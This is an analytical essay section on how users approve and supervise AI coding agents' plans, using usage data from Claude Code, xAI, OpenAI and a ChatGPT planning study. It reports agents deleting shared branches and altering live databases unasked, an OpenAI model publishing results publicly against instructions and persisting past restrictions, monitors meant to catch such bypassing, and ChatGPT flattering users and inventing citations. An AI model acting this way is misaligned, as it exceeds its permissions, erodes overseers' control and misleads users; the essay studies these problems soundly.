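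Relying on foresight makes it harder to improve a poor judge. Training on known results greatly improved a language model's forecasts of which research ideas would work. But if a MONA judge learned from the measured results of the agent's own work, it could learn that certain odd-looking steps tend to precede high scores, and approve them without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues rule out step ratings derived from outcomes for this reason. It would be safer to train the judge on results the agent could not have influenced, such as those of projects finished before the agent was trained, although these may be of little help in judging the unfamiliar plans that a more capable agent would propose.

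## How users approve plans in deployed agents

Farquhar and colleagues want developers to choose steps short enough for a judge to rate accurately. In the coding agents that people already use, the user makes much of that choice by deciding how often the agent must stop and ask. There are three points at which it can ask:

| What the user sees | When | What the user has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
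| A plan | Before the agent edits anything | Whether the whole sequence will reach the goal |
| A request to make one edit or run one command | During the work | Whether this action is safe and useful |
| The finished changes | Afterwards | Whether the result is right |

Even someone reviewing finished changes has to make some predictions, because the new payment system could pass its tests and still fail for real customers.

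### One task in Claude Code

Suppose the owner gives the 20-step payment job to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that, by default, the agent used to ask before every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new terminal sessions start in auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place.

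For a job this size, the owner would probably switch to plan mode first. They can open the agent's plan in a text editor and change it. To approve it, they have to choose between auto mode and manual approval of edits, so they decide whether the plan is good and how closely to supervise the work in a single step.

A user who chooses manual approval can still switch to a mode that allows file edits without approval and review all the changes later. In auto mode, the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, reach unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions that the agent has read. The agent then usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

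The classifier is meant to stop harmful or unrequested actions. It would normally allow a harmless but wrong edit at step 14, and the owner would not learn that the plan had become less likely to succeed. The documentation warns users not to replace review with auto mode for sensitive operations, which surely include work on a payment system.

xAI's agent keeps the two decisions further apart. It shows the plan for review even when the user has set it to approve every action automatically. xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements or high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

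### How often users approve and interrupt

Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission requests at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

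Many users have set their agents to skip some or all permission requests. By June 2026 about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without permission, and many of these rules allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how users' supervision of agents changes with experience, using data from before auto mode existed. A turn here is the work the agent does between receiving the user's message and when it next stops.

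| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. It also gives two reasons for caution: experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and new users approved each action partly because that was the default setting. A third is that some of the difference may come from which users stay, rather than from people changing their habits. The figure of over 40 per cent describes people who had reached 750 sessions, and anyone the agent kept disappointing would probably have given up long before that.

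Interruptions are better evidence than approvals that a user expects trouble, but many have other causes. In about 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help.

The agent also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35 per cent of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, which lets the user reconsider part of the plan when more is known. Auto mode now encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so current sessions may contain fewer of these stops.

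### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate mixes the user's treatment of good proposals with their treatment of bad ones. If a share $d$ of proposals are bad, then

$$\text{approval rate} = (1-d)\,a_{\text{good}} + d\,a_{\text{bad}}$$

where $a_{\text{good}}$ and $a_{\text{bad}}$ are the shares of good and bad proposals that the user approves. Developers can measure the left-hand side easily. The quality of the judgement depends on the three unknown numbers on the right. Here are three imaginary users who each approve 61 of 100 plans, the rate that Anthropic reports:

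| User | Plans that would succeed | Successes approved | Failures approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges perfectly | 61 of 100 | 61 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 61 of 100 | 37 | 24 |
| Rejects 39 good plans | 100 of 100 | 61 | 0 |

The 39 per cent rejection rate is a good sign that users read plans, since few people would send back so many without looking. It is weaker evidence that they can spot plans that would fail. In the controlled study of plan editing, people trusted flawed plans almost as often as sound ones. Users may also reject a workable plan because they want something different or one more feature. If users rejected every version at this rate until they were satisfied, they would read about 1.6 versions per task and every task would eventually go ahead.

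Approving 97 per cent of single actions could likewise be sensible if nearly all of them are safe. To check whether people catch the unsafe ones, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

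If users catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, a 97 per cent approval rate would be alarming. Suppose a user reviews 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and refuses 30. The user would stop one or two of the dangerous commands and approve the other eight or nine, while refusing about 29 harmless ones.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but so may the fact that people who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than the shop owner would be. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic checks beat manual review. Even so, an overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that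 Anthropic chose to be clearly dangerous, and a plan's weak points are usually much harder to see.

### Planning a trip or a diet with ChatGPT

Usage logs record what people approved but not what they were thinking. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, while they used ChatGPT to plan something long-term in their own lives. The topics included losing weight, a 14-day trip to Japan, preparing to make a film and getting on better with a girlfriend. In sessions of about two hours, participants thought aloud as they read the plans, and the researchers then grouped their comments into themes.

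Some doubts came from the task. The person planning to lose weight said, "I wasn't sure if it was going to work out." Others came from ChatGPT's mistakes. It planned one traveller's night-time arrival as if it were daytime and gave another participant citations that did not exist. People dealt with these doubts by asking again, checking facts elsewhere or simplifying the plan.

Wang and Liu found that ChatGPT eased users' uncertainty about how to plan by breaking large goals into small steps, but helped much less with their uncertainty about carrying the plan out. ChatGPT also tended to describe an ideal future and leave out setbacks, which they say sometimes made users overconfident. One participant said they would have believed it more if it had given fewer compliments.

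The participants sent 89 prompts. The largest group, 24, asked for more detail, and 15 searched for or checked information. None of the researchers' eight categories covers asking how a plan might fail, although one participant did ask whether an income goal was realistic. The template prompts that the researchers supplied may partly explain this. They asked for a plan, for more detail and for a revision, and about half of the participants mixed them with their own prompts.

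The interviews suggest how an AI-written plan could raise someone's confidence without raising the plan's chance of success. They can't show how often this happens, because the participants were already keen to try AI and gave no probabilities, and the researchers did not track which plans worked. Buehler's students also rarely thought about what might go wrong, even without a chatbot to encourage them.

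### Choices made hours after approval

The plan that a user approves usually covers what to do and leaves the agent to decide most of how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each message from a user set off about ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than 100. If every step of the payment plan took ten actions, the agent would take 200 actions after the owner approved 20 lines of text.

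The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the agent meets more situations that the plan didn't foresee. If there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that something forces the agent off the approved plan, the chance that it is still following the plan is 43 per cent after eight hours and 8 per cent after 24. By then the owner's forecast for the written plan matters less than how well the agent improvises.

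Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. For example, agents have deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and have tried to alter the structure of a live database. A user could have approved the general aim of either task without expecting these actions.

Most work in Claude Code is still short. The median turn in Anthropic's autonomy study lasted about 45 seconds, and even at the peak in January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 ran longer than about 45 minutes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), however, describes how an internal model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when staff began using it. In one test, the model was told to post results only to an internal chat, but it also published them on a public website, following the rules of the benchmark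 it was working on. It kept trying when it met restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up.

OpenAI had relied on checks of single actions, which block forbidden actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. It concluded that these were no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The company paused internal access and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

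OpenAI also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and trained the new one to do better. This affects plan approval because an approved plan is an instruction from the start of the run. The owner might have agreed at step 1 that the shop would stay online, and the agent might have lost that instruction by step 14.

With such a monitor, the user doesn't have to foresee everything at the start, but must judge a long record partway through the work when an alert arrives. AI judges were noticeably worse at comparing very long records, and a person who has been away for six hours may also find it hard. Because the monitor checks for broken limits, it could, like Claude Code's classifier, raise no alert while an agent stayed within its limits but carried out a plan that was going to fail.

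The public evidence for the monitor is limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, and says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It gives no detection rate or count of false alarms. It says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce needless interruptions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, so its low rating depended partly on the command happening to time out.

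### Forecasts without results

There appears to be no public data linking what users of a deployed agent expected from a plan to how the plan turned out. Developers record approvals, but nobody can tell from an approval alone how likely the user thought the plan was to succeed. The owner might approve the payment plan because they think it has a 95 per cent chance of working, or because they think it has a 55 per cent chance and expect to fix whatever breaks.

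Anthropic says it also cannot observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone went on to use the code. For its 400,000 sessions, it had an AI model read each transcript and decide whether the user had succeeded. The strictest measure also required evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. By that measure, 15 per cent of sessions succeeded when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28 to 33 per cent when the user seemed at least moderately skilled. Because a user's confirmation counts as evidence, a failed session can be recorded as a success if the user wrongly believes that the payment system works and says so.

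A developer could collect the missing data with little new technology. When users approve a plan, the developer could ask some of them how likely it is to work, save that version of the plan, and ask again a month later whether the result is still in use and doing its job. Detecting a large bias would not take many answers. If users gave each of 140 plans an 80 per cent chance, and such plans really succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the developer would have about a four in five chance of detecting the overconfidence with a sample of this size.

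The outcomes of rejected plans would still be unknown, because the agent never carries them out. McKenzie and Sansone could test the judges of Nigerian business plans only because they also followed the firms that lost. If users agreed, a developer could have agents carry out a random sample of rejected plans on copies of the users' projects. That would show whether the 39 per cent of plans that users turn down are worse than the ones they accept.
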